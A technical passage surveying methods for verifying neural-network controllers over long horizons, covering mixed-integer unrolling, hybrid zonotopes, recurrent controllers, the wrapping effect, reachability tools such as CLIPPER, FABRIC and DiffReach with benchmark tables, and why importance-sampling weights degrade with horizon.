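The number of variables can also overstate a problem's difficulty. Twenty decisions by the two-neuron controller need 40 binary variables, which allow about a trillion combinations. Except at s = 0, only two of those combinations occur, because a positive state stays positive and a negative one stays negative. A solver that splits on the sign of the first state therefore fixes all 40 variables.

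Disturbances remove that shortcut. If a disturbance of up to ±1 is added to the state at every step, the state can change sign each time, and all 2²⁰ sign sequences (about a million) become possible. Splitting an early neuron then fixes much less about the later ones. Without disturbances, the starting state alone determines the whole trajectory, so long horizons can be easier to verify than the variable count suggests.

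### Curved dynamics

To include the pendulum's sin θ, the engineer encloses the curve between piecewise-linear bounds and lets the solver choose any value between them. OVERT, an algorithm that Chelsea Sidrane and colleagues published in 2022, uses such bounds to verify neural controllers of nonlinear systems.

Between 0 and 1 radian, the sine curve rises above the straight line between its endpoints by at most 0.06. Ten shorter lines reduce the largest error to about 0.001. The curve bends downwards over this range, so it lies below all of its tangents, and the program can impose every tangent at once as an upper bound. The lower bound depends on which of the ten lines applies, and encoding that choice with one 0/1 variable per line adds 200 variables over 20 steps.

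The enclosure is an over-approximation, so a "safe" verdict also holds for the real pendulum, but a counterexample may not. The solver can choose the lowest permitted sine value at one step and the highest at the next, which no real pendulum does. With a single straight line, the error in the angular acceleration is up to 0.12 radians per second squared. Over one second, this can shift the angle by about 0.06 radians, or 3 degrees, if nothing corrects or amplifies it. The user can test a counterexample by simulating the true equations from the same starting state with the same pushes. If that run is safe, the enclosure needs more pieces and the solver has to start again.

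Some analyses approximate the physics instead of enclosing it within bounds. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) uses piecewise-linear approximations of the trigonometric functions in a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a lunar lander. Unless the program also includes the approximation error, its result applies to the approximate physics and may not hold for the original.

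### Reachable sets with on-off switches

For linear dynamics and a ReLU controller, the exact set of reachable states can be written down, usually as a hybrid zonotope. An ordinary zonotope consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. Two generators in a plane give a parallelogram. A hybrid zonotope also has binary generators, whose multipliers must be either −1 or 1, and linear equations that all the multipliers must satisfy.

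A hybrid zonotope needs only one binary generator to represent a ReLU. Setting the generator's multiplier to 1 selects the flat part of the function's graph, where the neuron is off, and −1 selects the sloping part. Applying a linear map to a hybrid zonotope, or intersecting it with another, gives a hybrid zonotope, so a set can be passed through the controller and the dynamics exactly.

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) works backwards from the unsafe set, computing the set of all states from which the loop enters it in exactly one step, then in exactly two, and so on up to T. The system is safe for T steps if and only if none of these sets overlaps the starting set.

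Every backward step adds one binary generator per ReLU. If the state region and the unsafe set have none of their own, the T-step set has

T × (number of ReLUs in the controller)

binary generators. One of their controllers has 15 neurons and a force limited to ±1. Enforcing the limit takes two more ReLUs, so five steps give 5 × 17 = 85 binary generators. The other controller steers a ground robot with two limited inputs, which makes 19 ReLUs and 95 binary generators. An earlier method by two of the same researchers had grown exponentially with the number of neurons.

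Construction only stacks matrices, so building all five sets took just 0.05 seconds in the first example and 0.01 in the second. The solver then has to search to decide whether a set overlaps the starting region. This is a mixed-integer program, with 85 binary variables for the fifth step of the first example, and the checks took 0.64 and 0.75 seconds. A hybrid zonotope is essentially the unrolled program stored as a set, so it does not change the worst-case solving time.

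Exactness did change the verdict in the first example. Two methods based on linear programming took 1.2 and 11.7 seconds to compute over-approximated sets, and both wrongly flagged the system as unsafe. (They ran in a different programming language, so the times are only roughly comparable.)

Zhang and colleagues gave a binary generator to every neuron, stable or not. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) instead uses CROWN to find the unstable neurons first. The test system has two carts with springs and dampers. One recurrent network with four hidden neurons approximates the carts and another with eight approximates their controller, so the reachable sets are exact only for these networks.

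The running total of unstable neurons was 3 after one update, 5 after two, 6 after three and 9 after four. Four updates contain 48 hidden neurons, counting each copy separately, so CROWN removed most of the variables. However, the starting region was small, and four updates cover only 0.4 seconds of motion.

They also let the user cap the number of binary generators. The method ranks all unstable neurons, across every layer and time step, by the area of the relaxation triangle, which for bounds l and u is

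−u·l/2

Neurons with the largest triangles keep their exact form, and the relaxation replaces the rest. Zhang and Xu prove that raising the cap never enlarges the computed set, and makes it exact once the cap covers every unstable neuron. Ranking by area is a rule of thumb. Bounds of ±1 and bounds of −10 and 0.1 give triangles of the same area, though the first is about five times as tall. Zhang and Xu compared a cap of two with a cap of nine, which is exact, but gave no running times, so the experiment demonstrates the trade-off but not how far the method scales.

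### Controllers with memory

A recurrent controller carries a hidden state from one decision to the next, so errors in the bounds can build up in its memory even when the environment does nothing. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a three-neuron network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1:

y₁ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0)

y₂ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)

z(t) = max(y₁ − y₂ + z(t−1), 0), starting from z(0) = 0

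Because y₁ never exceeds y₂, z stays at zero. Interval bounds only establish that y₁ is at most 1 and y₂ is at least 0, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step. The mixed-integer program gets the exact answer. The bounds still simplify it by showing that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ needs no binary variable.

Their method tries bound propagation first. If that is inconclusive, it builds the mixed-integer program with every provably stable neuron already fixed. This is a form of bounded model checking, which checks every trajectory up to a fixed length.

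The clearest measurements come from a lunar lander in wind, with a controller that has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. The task was to determine whether the lander's tilt stays below a given angle at step t. RNSVerify, a tool from 2019, converts the recurrent network into an equivalent feed-forward network whose size grows rapidly with the number of steps. A later encoding by Hosseini and Lomuscio keeps the memory as a variable and adds one set of constraints per step. The times below are for a tilt limit of 6 degrees, with a timeout of 10,000 seconds per run.

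| Step t | RNSVerify | Direct encoding | Direct encoding with bounds (Hosseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 6 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 6 | timed out | 93 s | 73 s |
| 8 | timed out | 336 s | 193 s |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392 s | 396 s |

Bound propagation alone settled the first two steps for all three angle limits that Hosseini and colleagues tried, but it settled the third step for only one of them. Every later step needed the mixed-integer program. They describe the improvement over the direct encoding as about an order of magnitude, but at ten steps it is a factor of about four.

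Their method's running time grew eightfold between steps 5 and 10. If it kept growing at that rate, step 20 would take about seven hours and step 30 about 18 days.

Network size has a similar effect. In another test, Hosseini and colleagues checked whether a pendulum controller eventually swings the pendulum upright, searching up to 20 steps ahead. For a controller with ten recurrent neurons, the four versions of the question took 32 to 183 seconds. With 20 neurons, they took 2,156 to 6,903 seconds. With two layers of ten, three of the four timed out.

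Adding agents adds networks to each time step. Hosseini and colleagues also tested groups of two and four agents that had to reach landmarks, with two recurrent layers of eight neurons per agent. Solving time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, and the experiment stopped at nine steps.

### Environments that make choices

An environment may also have several discrete options at each step. Suppose a collision-avoidance system tells the pilot to climb, and the pilot can respond with one of three accelerations. Over ten advisories, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of responses, even from a single starting state.

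The verifier can put all the options into one program, with 0/1 variables that select the pilot's response at each step. One bad sequence is enough to prove a safety failure, so the program needs only one copy of the controller per step, and its size grows in proportion to the horizon. Alternatively, the verifier can write a separate, smaller program for each sequence. There may be 59,049 of these programs, but they can run in parallel, and the search stops at the first failure.

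Whether one combined program is faster than a separate program for each sequence depends mostly on the bounds. On an icy grid, an agent that tries to move down may slide left or right instead. In a program for one sequence of slides, the agent's square is known exactly at each step. A combined program has to use bounds that cover all three squares, and its relaxation can place a third of the agent on each. If the options lead to similar states, as with slightly different accelerations, the combined bounds stay tight and one program is usually better.

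The compact program does not work for some specifications, such as "whatever the pilot does first, some later response avoids a collision". A counterexample is a first response after which every later response ends in a collision, so the program has to follow all the later branches together. With three options per step, the number of copies can triple with each additional step.

### Seventy steps of an optimisation algorithm

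Much longer horizons are possible when the loop is well behaved. Some controllers solve a small optimisation problem at every time step instead of using a neural network. They repeat a simple update until a deadline, often a few milliseconds away, so the designer has to know how good the answer will be after a fixed number of updates.

Ranjan, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, compute the largest change that any variable can undergo in the final update of a first-order method, across a family of problems. This change tends to zero as the algorithm converges. A typical update multiplies the variables by a matrix and then clips them to a permitted range. Clipping is piecewise linear, so K updates can be unrolled in the same way as K steps of a closed loop.

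One test involves recovering a signal with 20 entries, most of them zero, from 15 noisy measurements. At each update, every entry passes through a function with three straight pieces, which takes two binary variables to encode, so 15 updates need up to 600. The plain encoding could not get beyond 15 updates within the two-hour limit. With better bounds, the method reached 40 updates, which need up to 1,600 binary variables.

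Some of those bounds came from solving the problem for K = 1, then K = 2, and so on. If δₖ is the largest possible change at update k, then no variable can be further from its starting range after K updates than

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

For an algorithm that converges quickly, this sum levels off, unlike the interval bounds in the two-neuron loop. Ranjan and colleagues also used limits from convergence theory and three rounds of optimisation-based bound tightening. They found that without the tightening, the big-M constants became too large for the method to scale.

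The method reached 50 updates for a quadcopter controller and 70 for routing goods through a network with 63 links. By the same count, the routing problem has up to 141 binary variables per update, or 9,870 in total, while the lunar lander's controller has only 640 neuron copies over ten steps. The method could probably handle this larger problem partly because every update clips the flow on each link to between 0 and 5, so those bounds cannot keep widening. The limits from convergence theory never helped on this problem.

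"Exact" here means within a tolerance, as the solver stops once the worst case it has found is within 5 percent of the proven maximum. Even with that tolerance, the result on the signal problem was almost 100 times lower than the bound from a standard method that considers a much broader class of problems. The computation also showed that the change per update sometimes rises before it falls. An acceptable result after 30 updates therefore does not guarantee one after 31, and each number of updates K needs its own program.

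### When there is no last step

Some specifications, such as "the pole never falls", have no final step. A verifier can check T = 1, then T = 2, and so on. This search eventually finds a failure if a piecewise-linear system has one, but it may go on forever if the system is safe.

No algorithm can fix this for every system. In 1994, Pascal Koiran, Michel Cosnard and Max Garzon proved that repeatedly applying a piecewise-linear map to a point in the plane can simulate any computer program. A verifier that could always tell whether the point reaches a given region could also tell whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

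The simulation stores a program's memory in the digits of numbers. A Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, has a tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol at a time. In this example, the symbols are 0, 1 and 2. If the symbols to the right of the head are 1, 2, 1, the system stores them as 0.121. To move the head right, it multiplies by ten to get 1.21. The whole part, 1, is the symbol now under the head, and the remaining 0.21 is the rest of the tape to the right. A second number stores the symbols to the left of the head. If that number is 0.2 and the machine writes a 1 before moving right, it becomes (1 + 0.2)/10 = 0.12.

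Taking the whole part of a number normally requires a sudden jump, which a ReLU network cannot produce. But the digits never exceed 2, so the fractional part is always below 0.3 and values between 1.3 and 2 never occur. The network's output can rise gradually from 1 to 2 inside that gap and still be exact for every number that occurs. The construction works even if the controller does all the computing and the dynamics are linear.

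Hosseini and colleagues state that verification without a time limit is also undecidable in general for controllers with memory. The proof requires numbers with unlimited digits. A deterministic digital system with two 32-bit state variables has at most 2⁶⁴ states (about 18 billion billion), so it must eventually repeat itself, and a computer could in principle check every state.

Some properties of particular systems can also be proved or disproved, even though the general problem is undecidable. A finite search can disprove "the pendulum eventually swings upright" by finding a trajectory that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal, because the system can then repeat that loop forever. To prove that something never happens, the verifier can look for a set of safe states that the system cannot leave. For a cart-pole controller with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons each,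 Hosseini and colleagues found such a set in 5 to 12 seconds for each of four angle limits. With the same 32 neurons in a single layer, the search timed out for two of the four limits.

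## Bounding reachable states step by step

An unrolled program becomes harder to solve with every added step because the solver has to handle all the steps together. Set propagation handles them one at a time. The tool computes a set that contains every possible next state, then repeats the calculation from that set. Each step needs only one copy of the controller, so 50 steps take about 50 times as long as one. But each set is slightly too large, so the next calculation starts from some unreachable states as well as the reachable ones.

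The method is sound by induction. If the set for step 7 contains every state the system can reach at that step, and the one-step calculation includes every successor of those states, then the set for step 8 contains every state reachable at step 8. In the simplest version, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes, a network verifier bounds each state variable after one step. These bounds form a box, which is the input for the next step.

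### The rotating square

The standard example of how the excess compounds comes from Ramon Moore, who pioneered interval arithmetic in the 1960s. Suppose the possible states fill a square, and the system turns the square by 45 degrees at every step. (A weight on a frictionless spring does this in the plane of position and velocity, if the units are chosen suitably.) The true set never changes size. But the smallest upright box around a square turned by an angle θ is wider than the square by a factor of

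|cos θ| + |sin θ|

At 45 degrees, the box is √2, or about 1.41, times as wide as the square. The tool then turns the box instead of the original square, so the next box is wider by another factor of √2. After 8 steps the box is 16 times as wide as the true square, and after 20 steps it is 1,024 times as wide.

Shorter time steps make this worse. One full turn in eight 45-degree steps makes the box 16 times as wide, while 360 one-degree steps make it about 480 times as wide.

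The excess arises because a box does not capture how position and velocity depend on each other. After a 45-degree turn, the square stands on one corner, so when position is at its maximum, velocity must be in the middle of its range. A box is defined only by the range of each variable, so it also includes states where both are at their maximum, which the system cannot reach.

This growth, called the wrapping effect, can make a stable system look unstable. For a linear system x(t+1) = A·x(t), *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) explains that the boxes grow according to |A|, the matrix A with its minus signs removed. If the square also shrinks by 10 percent at every step, the box still grows by a factor of 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27, per step. After 20 steps, the true square is 12 percent of its original width, while the box is about 125 times as wide as the original square.

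One remedy is to cover the set with many small boxes instead of one large one. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) applies this to a rotating square, where keeping a fixed precision takes more and more boxes as time passes.

### What an inconclusive result means

Suppose the shrinking square starts 0.1 wide, and a state is unsafe if either variable is more than 1 from the centre. The computed box first overlaps the unsafe region at step 13, when the true set is less than 0.04 wide. The tool then has to return "inconclusive", even though the system is steadily converging to the centre.

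When a tool cannot prove a system safe, it gives the same answer as it does for a system that really does fail. Xie and Alanwar (2026) therefore say in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that this answer carries no information. The user learns only that the bounds were too loose for a proof.

### Sets that can rotate

Zonotopes avoid the rotation problem. The tool can rotate a zonotope exactly by rotating its centre and each of its generator vectors. This doesn't change the number of generators, so a square still has two after any number of rotations.

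Real systems also have disturbances and approximation errors. To account for these, the tool adds a small box at every step, which introduces one new generator per state variable. With 12 state variables, a set that begins with 12 generators has 612 after 50 steps. To keep the computation fast, the tool periodically replaces the zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators.

A verifier can remove surplus generators by enclosing them in an upright box, but repeated boxing brings back the wrapping effect. It can also stretch some of the remaining generators until they cover the surplus, which adds a different error if those generators are far from perpendicular. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) chooses between the two for each generator by estimating how much the set would widen at the next step. On eleven nonlinear scenarios, this gave tighter final sets than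 the older methods in almost all cases and took about 10 percent longer on average. Some runs with the older methods failed because the sets grew out of control.

### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

Zonotopes handle linear maps exactly, but most physical systems have nonlinear dynamics. A Taylor model replaces a nonlinear function with a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remaining error. For example, sin θ is close to θ − θ³/6. If θ stays within ±0.5, the error is at most 0.5⁵/120, or about 0.0003. If θ stays within ±2, a range four times as wide, the bound is about a thousand times as large, at 0.27. Wide sets therefore produce large errors, which make the next set wider still. As a result, a run can keep tight bounds for many steps and then fail within a few.

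The same idea works in continuous time. The tool guesses an error interval for a short time step, substitutes it into the equations of motion and computes the resulting error interval. If the new interval lies inside the guess, the guess was valid. Otherwise the tool enlarges the guess and tries again. The result, called a flowpipe, covers every moment within the step as well as its end.

Polynomial zonotopes extend ordinary zonotopes by letting the multipliers appear in products and powers, so the sets can be curved. They can represent the image of a set under polynomial dynamics exactly, but the number of terms grows quickly. A general polynomial of degree four has 15 terms in two variables and 1,820 in twelve.

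A higher degree can make a Taylor enclosure wider. Xie and Alanwar study functions such as 1/(1 + 25x²), whose Taylor series at zero converges only for x between −0.2 and 0.2. For x between −1 and 1, a degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 30 million times wider than the function's true range, and adding terms widens it further. A degree-10 Chebyshev polynomial, which fits the whole interval instead of its centre, gives an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Similar problems affect sigmoid gates, which some controllers use to switch smoothly between modes. Chebyshev polynomials would help much less with the pendulum, because the Taylor series for sine converges everywhere.

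Tools also differ in how they connect the physics to the neural network. CORA carries polynomial zonotopes through both. CROWN-Reach bounds the network with CROWN and passes the result to Flow*, a Taylor-model tool. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) points out that such combinations typically convert the Taylor model to plain intervals before bounding the network. This conversion discards the correlations the Taylor model tracked.

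### Concrete and symbolic propagation

Concrete propagation computes a new box at each step and discards information about how its variables depend on those from earlier steps. Symbolic propagation expresses each later state in terms of the starting state and the disturbances, and computes numerical bounds only at the end.

For the rotating square, a symbolic method multiplies the 20 rotations together before it draws a box. Twenty rotations of 45 degrees are equivalent to a half turn, so the final box is exactly as wide as the original square. The concrete method's final box is 1,024 times as wide.

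This precision takes more computation. To bound the state at step t, a symbolic method works back through t copies of the controller and the physics. Over 20 steps, this takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 single-step calculations, compared with 20 for the concrete method. The extra work is manageable with bound propagation, but not in an unrolled mixed-integer program.

Symbolic bounds are not exact for curved functions either. To bound sin θ with straight lines, the tool needs the range of θ at that step, which usually comes from a concrete pass. If the concrete boxes are already very large, the lines will be loose, and so will the symbolic bounds.

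### Why splitting the starting region gets expensive

Smaller sets have smaller errors, so a tool can cut the starting region into pieces, analyse each separately and combine the results. Halving the range of each state variable gives 4 pieces for the pendulum, which has two variables, and 4,096 for an aircraft with 12.

Longer horizons require smaller starting pieces, and therefore more of them. To keep the excess after 20 steps no wider than the rotating square itself, the starting pieces must be about 1,000 times narrower than the square, so about a million are needed. A 12-dimensional system with the same growth would need about 10³⁶ pieces. Hamilton–Jacobi methods, which work on a grid over the state space, also scale exponentially with dimension.

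Graphics processors help to some extent by letting α,β-CROWN bound tens of thousands of pieces at once. Instead of splitting every variable, the tool can split only the one with the largest product of range width and coefficient in the current linear bound. This works well when only a few variables matter. Disturbances count as variables too, so the pendulum's 20 pushes add 20 dimensions that the tool may have to split.

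### CLIPPER: splitting the whole closed loop

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues introduced CLIPPER, which applies the branch-and-bound method of network verifiers to the controller and the physics together. It represents the whole run as a neural feedback graph, whose inputs are the starting state and the disturbance at each step. Every step contains a copy of the controller, a node for each curved term in the physics, and a linear layer that computes

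x(t+1) = x(t) + δ · [F(x(t)) + B·u(x(t)) + d(t)]

Here δ is the length of a time step, F is the physics without the controller, and B determines which variables the controller's action u affects. CLIPPER uses linear bounds throughout and has no 0/1 variables, unlike the unrolled mixed-integer program it resembles. The linear bounds also let it handle sigmoid and tanh controllers, which the big-M encoding cannot represent.

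To bound a curved term, CLIPPER starts with safe upper and lower values on a grid of points. For sin θ between 0 and 1, the lower values could be 0 at θ = 0, 0.479 at θ = 0.5 and 0.841 at θ = 1. It then chooses a slope a and shifts the line down until no grid value lies below it:

sin θ ≥ a·θ + (the smallest value of L(p) − a·p over all grid points p)

L(p) is the lower value at point p. A slope of 0.841 gives the bound 0.841·θ, and a slope of 1 gives θ − 0.159. Every slope gives a valid bound, so CLIPPER can tune the slope by gradient descent, as α,β-CROWN does for neurons. The same formula gives a plane for a function of two variables, such as speed times the cosine of the heading.

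A general network verifier would instead break that product into a cosine and a multiplication and bound each separately. Akinwande and colleagues compared the approaches on a simplified car called Unicycle. At step 15, bounding the operations separately gave sets with about 3.3 times less volume, but took 88 seconds instead of 12.

If the bounds are too loose for a proof, CLIPPER splits the problem. It can divide the range of a state variable at any time step, or fix an unstable neuron as on or off. To choose a split, it uses the gradient to estimate how much each one would improve the final bound. Dividing a state variable's range at step 15, for example, tightens every curved term that depends on that variable at that step, without first splitting the starting region into more pieces. With a budget of 96 pieces, choosing among all these splits reduced the volume of the final set by a factor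 of 1.4 on Unicycle and 1.7 on a spacecraft-like rotating body, compared with splitting only the starting region, but took 15 to 25 percent longer.

CLIPPER uses concrete propagation by default and switches to symbolic propagation at steps where the safety check fails. Akinwande and colleagues tested it on 12 problems from the 2025 competition for closed-loop verifiers. The table gives times in seconds. An asterisk means the specification is false, so the time is for computing the sets, not for a proof. A cross means the tool stopped with an error or with sets too loose to be useful, and "n/s" means it does not support the problem.

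| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum* | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cart with rotating weight 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | × | 562 |
| Cart with rotating weight 2* | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | n/s |
| Cart with rotating weight 3* | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | n/s |
| Robot navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 | 265 | × | × | n/s |
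| Robot navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 106 | 7.4 | × | × | n/s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | × | × | × | × | n/s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 | 13.3 | × | × | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | × | 20.0 | 2.4 | n/s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | × | 12.0 |
| Airplane* | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | × | 61.1 | × | n/s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | × | × | × | × | n/s |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight true specifications and computed sets for all four false ones. CORA handled eight problems in total, immrax seven, and CROWN-Reach four. OvertPoly, which builds mixed-integer programs, also handled four. An older mixed-integer tool, OVERTVerify, handled the same four and took four and a half hours on Unicycle.

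CORA was faster than CLIPPER on Unicycle and on both navigation problems, where the vehicle's heading turns. CLIPPER stores its concrete sets as boxes, so it has the rotating-square problem and has to split more to compensate. CORA's zonotopes turn with the vehicle, but they require more computation as the number of state variables grows, which is probably why CORA failed on two of the larger problems.

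The number of variables does not explain every result. Spacecraft docking has four variables and linear physics, yet every tool that supports it failed. Its starting region is 36 metres wide in each direction, whereas Unicycle's is 5 centimetres wide. The two navigation problems have the same physics, starting region and network architecture, but the second controller had adversarial training, which exposes a network to worst-case inputs. CLIPPER verified the second controller eight times as fast as the first, and CORA verified it 36 times as fast.

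As with the pendulum, these comparisons simplify each problem's physics by holding rates of change constant within each step, so the proofs do not cover the original continuous systems. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues modified its code. Its results here may therefore not reflect how well it works on the problems it was built for.

### When the network is the harder part

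CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of these problems. The Unicycle controller has 500 neurons, but only seven were unstable during the first concrete pass. Most of the looseness came from the bounds on the physics, so splitting neurons would have helped little.

A braking system that works from camera images has only two state variables, distance and speed, and its physics is linear. But a single convolutional network generates a synthetic camera image from the distance and four noise values, then chooses the braking force. In 2025, Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak divided the state space into 10,000 cells and analysed up to three control steps at a time with α,β-CROWN. For 3,868 cells, they found neither a proof of safety nor a simulated crash.

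CLIPPER proved 1,116 of those cells safe, using three kinds of argument. The first shows that the car would stop in time from drag alone, which requires no analysis of the network. The others use concrete and symbolic propagation. The image experiments took 120 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and 2,752 cells are still undecided. Akinwande and colleagues expect that deciding these will require splitting neurons as well as states.

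### Working from both ends

Another way to limit the growth of errors is to shorten each chain of approximations. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) propagates sets forward from the start for some steps and backward from the goal or the unsafe region for the rest. In the rotating-square example, 20 boxed steps widen the set by a factor of 1,024, while ten steps from each end widen each set by a factor of 32.

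The backward set FABRIC computes depends on the property being proved. To prove that the system avoids an unsafe region, the set must contain every state from which some disturbance could lead there, even if it also contains others. The proof succeeds if the last forward set does not overlap this backward set and the earlier forward sets avoid the unsafe region. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the backward set must contain only states from which every allowed disturbance leads to the goal, even if it misses some, and the last forward set must fit entirely inside it.

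Going backwards is difficult because many states can lead to the same next state. FABRIC begins with the whole operating region, uses a mixed-integer program to find a smaller box that contains all the predecessors, and then repeats the search within that box. On the attitude-control problem, repeating the search made the five-step backward set about 200 times smaller in volume. The final set was about 3,000 times smaller than the one from an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP, and took less time to compute.

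Because backward steps take a lot of computation, FABRIC uses them for at most a quarter of the horizon. For Unicycle, it takes 47 steps forward and 3 backward. The table compares FABRIC with the same group's forward-only method. For each problem, Akinwande and colleagues trained controllers of three sizes, the largest with four times as many neurons as the smallest.

| Problem | Controller | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reach the goal | FABRIC, avoid the unsafe region |
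|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | Small | 2 s | 11 s | 6 s |
| Cart with rotating weight | Large | 3 s | 17 s | 9 s |
| Unicycle | Small | 1,303 s | 281 s | 292 s |
| Unicycle | Large | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Attitude control | Small | 6,980 s | 8,365 s | 4,001 s |
| Attitude control | Large | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

On Unicycle, FABRIC checked a single property four to eight times as fast as a forward run. But a forward run checks both properties at once, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. When checking both, FABRIC was about two to four times as fast on Unicycle and about half as fast on attitude control. On the easy cart problem, the backward steps only added work.

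Quadrupling the number of neurons increased the forward-only time for attitude control by just 3 percent. As with CLIPPER, most of the difficulty on these problems seems to come from the physics.

### Many sets in parallel

Simpler sets can make the calculation fast enough to repeat thousands of times. DiffReach, which Shen and Chou released in May 2026, uses Taylor models with a fixed, nearly linear form, so the memory for each set grows only with the square of the number of state variables. It keeps the linear dependence on earlier variables, unlike tools that pass plain intervals between the physics and the network. All sets have the same format, so a graphics processor can handle a large batch at once.

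Shen and Chou tested DiffReach on a randomly initialised network with three layers of 96 neurons, which stood in for the system's dynamics. Over ten steps from 128 starting sets, DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as CROWN, but CROWN's sets were slightly tighter because CROWN bounds all the steps jointly. On a quadrotor in continuous time, immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach, but up to 95 percent of immrax's runs produced infinitely large sets.

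The largest test used a swarm of six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables. DiffReach computed 100 steps in 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor with 12 variables. Its position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. Simulations can miss extreme states, so the true ratio may be smaller.

This result is consistent with the failure of every tool on the 12-variable quadrotor problem in the competition. Shen and Chou let each position and velocity vary by ±0.05 at the start, while the competition problem allows ±0.4. Splitting the larger range into pieces the size of the smaller one takes eight pieces for each of the six variables, or 262,144 in total. The controllers also differ, and the swarm test measured only the size of the sets and had no specification to prove.

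A robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder to bound tightly. DiffReach's ranges for the position of the arm's tip were 1.8 and 2.0 times as wide as the simulated ones. With 512 pieces, they were still 1.5 and 1.4 times as wide. Halving the range of each of the 40 variables would take about a trillion pieces.

Fast calculation also lets engineers use reachable sets while they design a controller. DiffReach can compute how a small change to the network's weights affects the size of the sets, so Shen and Chou added a penalty for large sets during training. The resulting models had much tighter sets and performed only slightly worse at their main task. A planner also used the sets to choose new actions about ten times per second for a real robot arm pushing a T-shaped block.

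The bounds still loosen over long horizons. For a quadrotor flown by a neural controller in continuous time, DiffReach's sets had a median volume 1.9 times that of the simulated sets over the original horizon, and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. Splitting the roll, pitch and yaw angles into a total of eight pieces reduced the ratio for the longer horizon to 6.2. These medians exclude runs whose sets became infinite, which made up 42 percent of runs without splitting and 24 percent with it.

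## Why importance sampling degrades over long horizons

Importance sampling avoids the search trees of mixed-integer programs and the growing sets of reachability tools, but it also degrades over long horizons. Each run's importance weight is a product with one factor per time step, so small mismatches at each step can compound into a large error over the whole run.

### One ratio per time step

The estimator averages over N simulated runs, counting each failing run at its importance weight and every other run as zero. In a sequential system, the probability of a run is itself a product. It multiplies the probability of the starting state by the probability of each disturbance and of each resulting state. The sampler changes only the disturbances. As Corso and colleagues point out, everything else cancels when the true probability is divided by the proposal's, which leaves

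w = [p(d(1))/q(d(1))] · [p(d(2))/q(d(2))] · … · [p(d(T))/q(d(T))]

Here p and q are the true and proposal densities of each disturbance, and both may depend on the current state. The cancellation lets an engineer who knows these densities treat the simulator as a black box.

The drawback is that the variance multiplies too. Write r for the ratio at one step and E for an average over runs from the proposal. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight, or second moment, is

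E[w²] = (E[r²])ᵀ

*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such weights across the sciences and derives the exponential growth from this formula. The average of r is always 1, so the average of r² is above 1 unless the proposal is identical to the true distribution.

Suppose the pushes on the pendulum follow a standard normal distribution, and the proposal moves their mean from 0 to 0.5 to make a fall more likely. A push of size d then has likelihood ratio r = exp(0.125 − 0.5d), and the average of r² under the proposal is exp(0.25), or about 1.28. Over T steps, the second moment of the product of the ratios is exp(0.25T), which is about 148 for 20 steps and 5 × 10²¹ for 200.

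The variance of the weighted estimate can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the steps are not independent. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) proved this for off-policy evaluation, which uses the same weights to predict how well one policy would perform from data collected under another. Their proof assumes that the process settles into steady long-run behaviour and that the one-step ratios stay within fixed limits.

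### A few runs carry the weight

The average weight is exactly 1 at every horizon, but the typical weight is not. For the shifted pushes, the calculation gives:

| Steps | Second moment of the weight | Median weight | Runs that carry half of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 148 | 0.08 | 1 in 79 |
| 50 | 270,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 4,900 |
| 100 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.000004 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 200 | 5 × 10²¹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 1 in 1.3 trillion |

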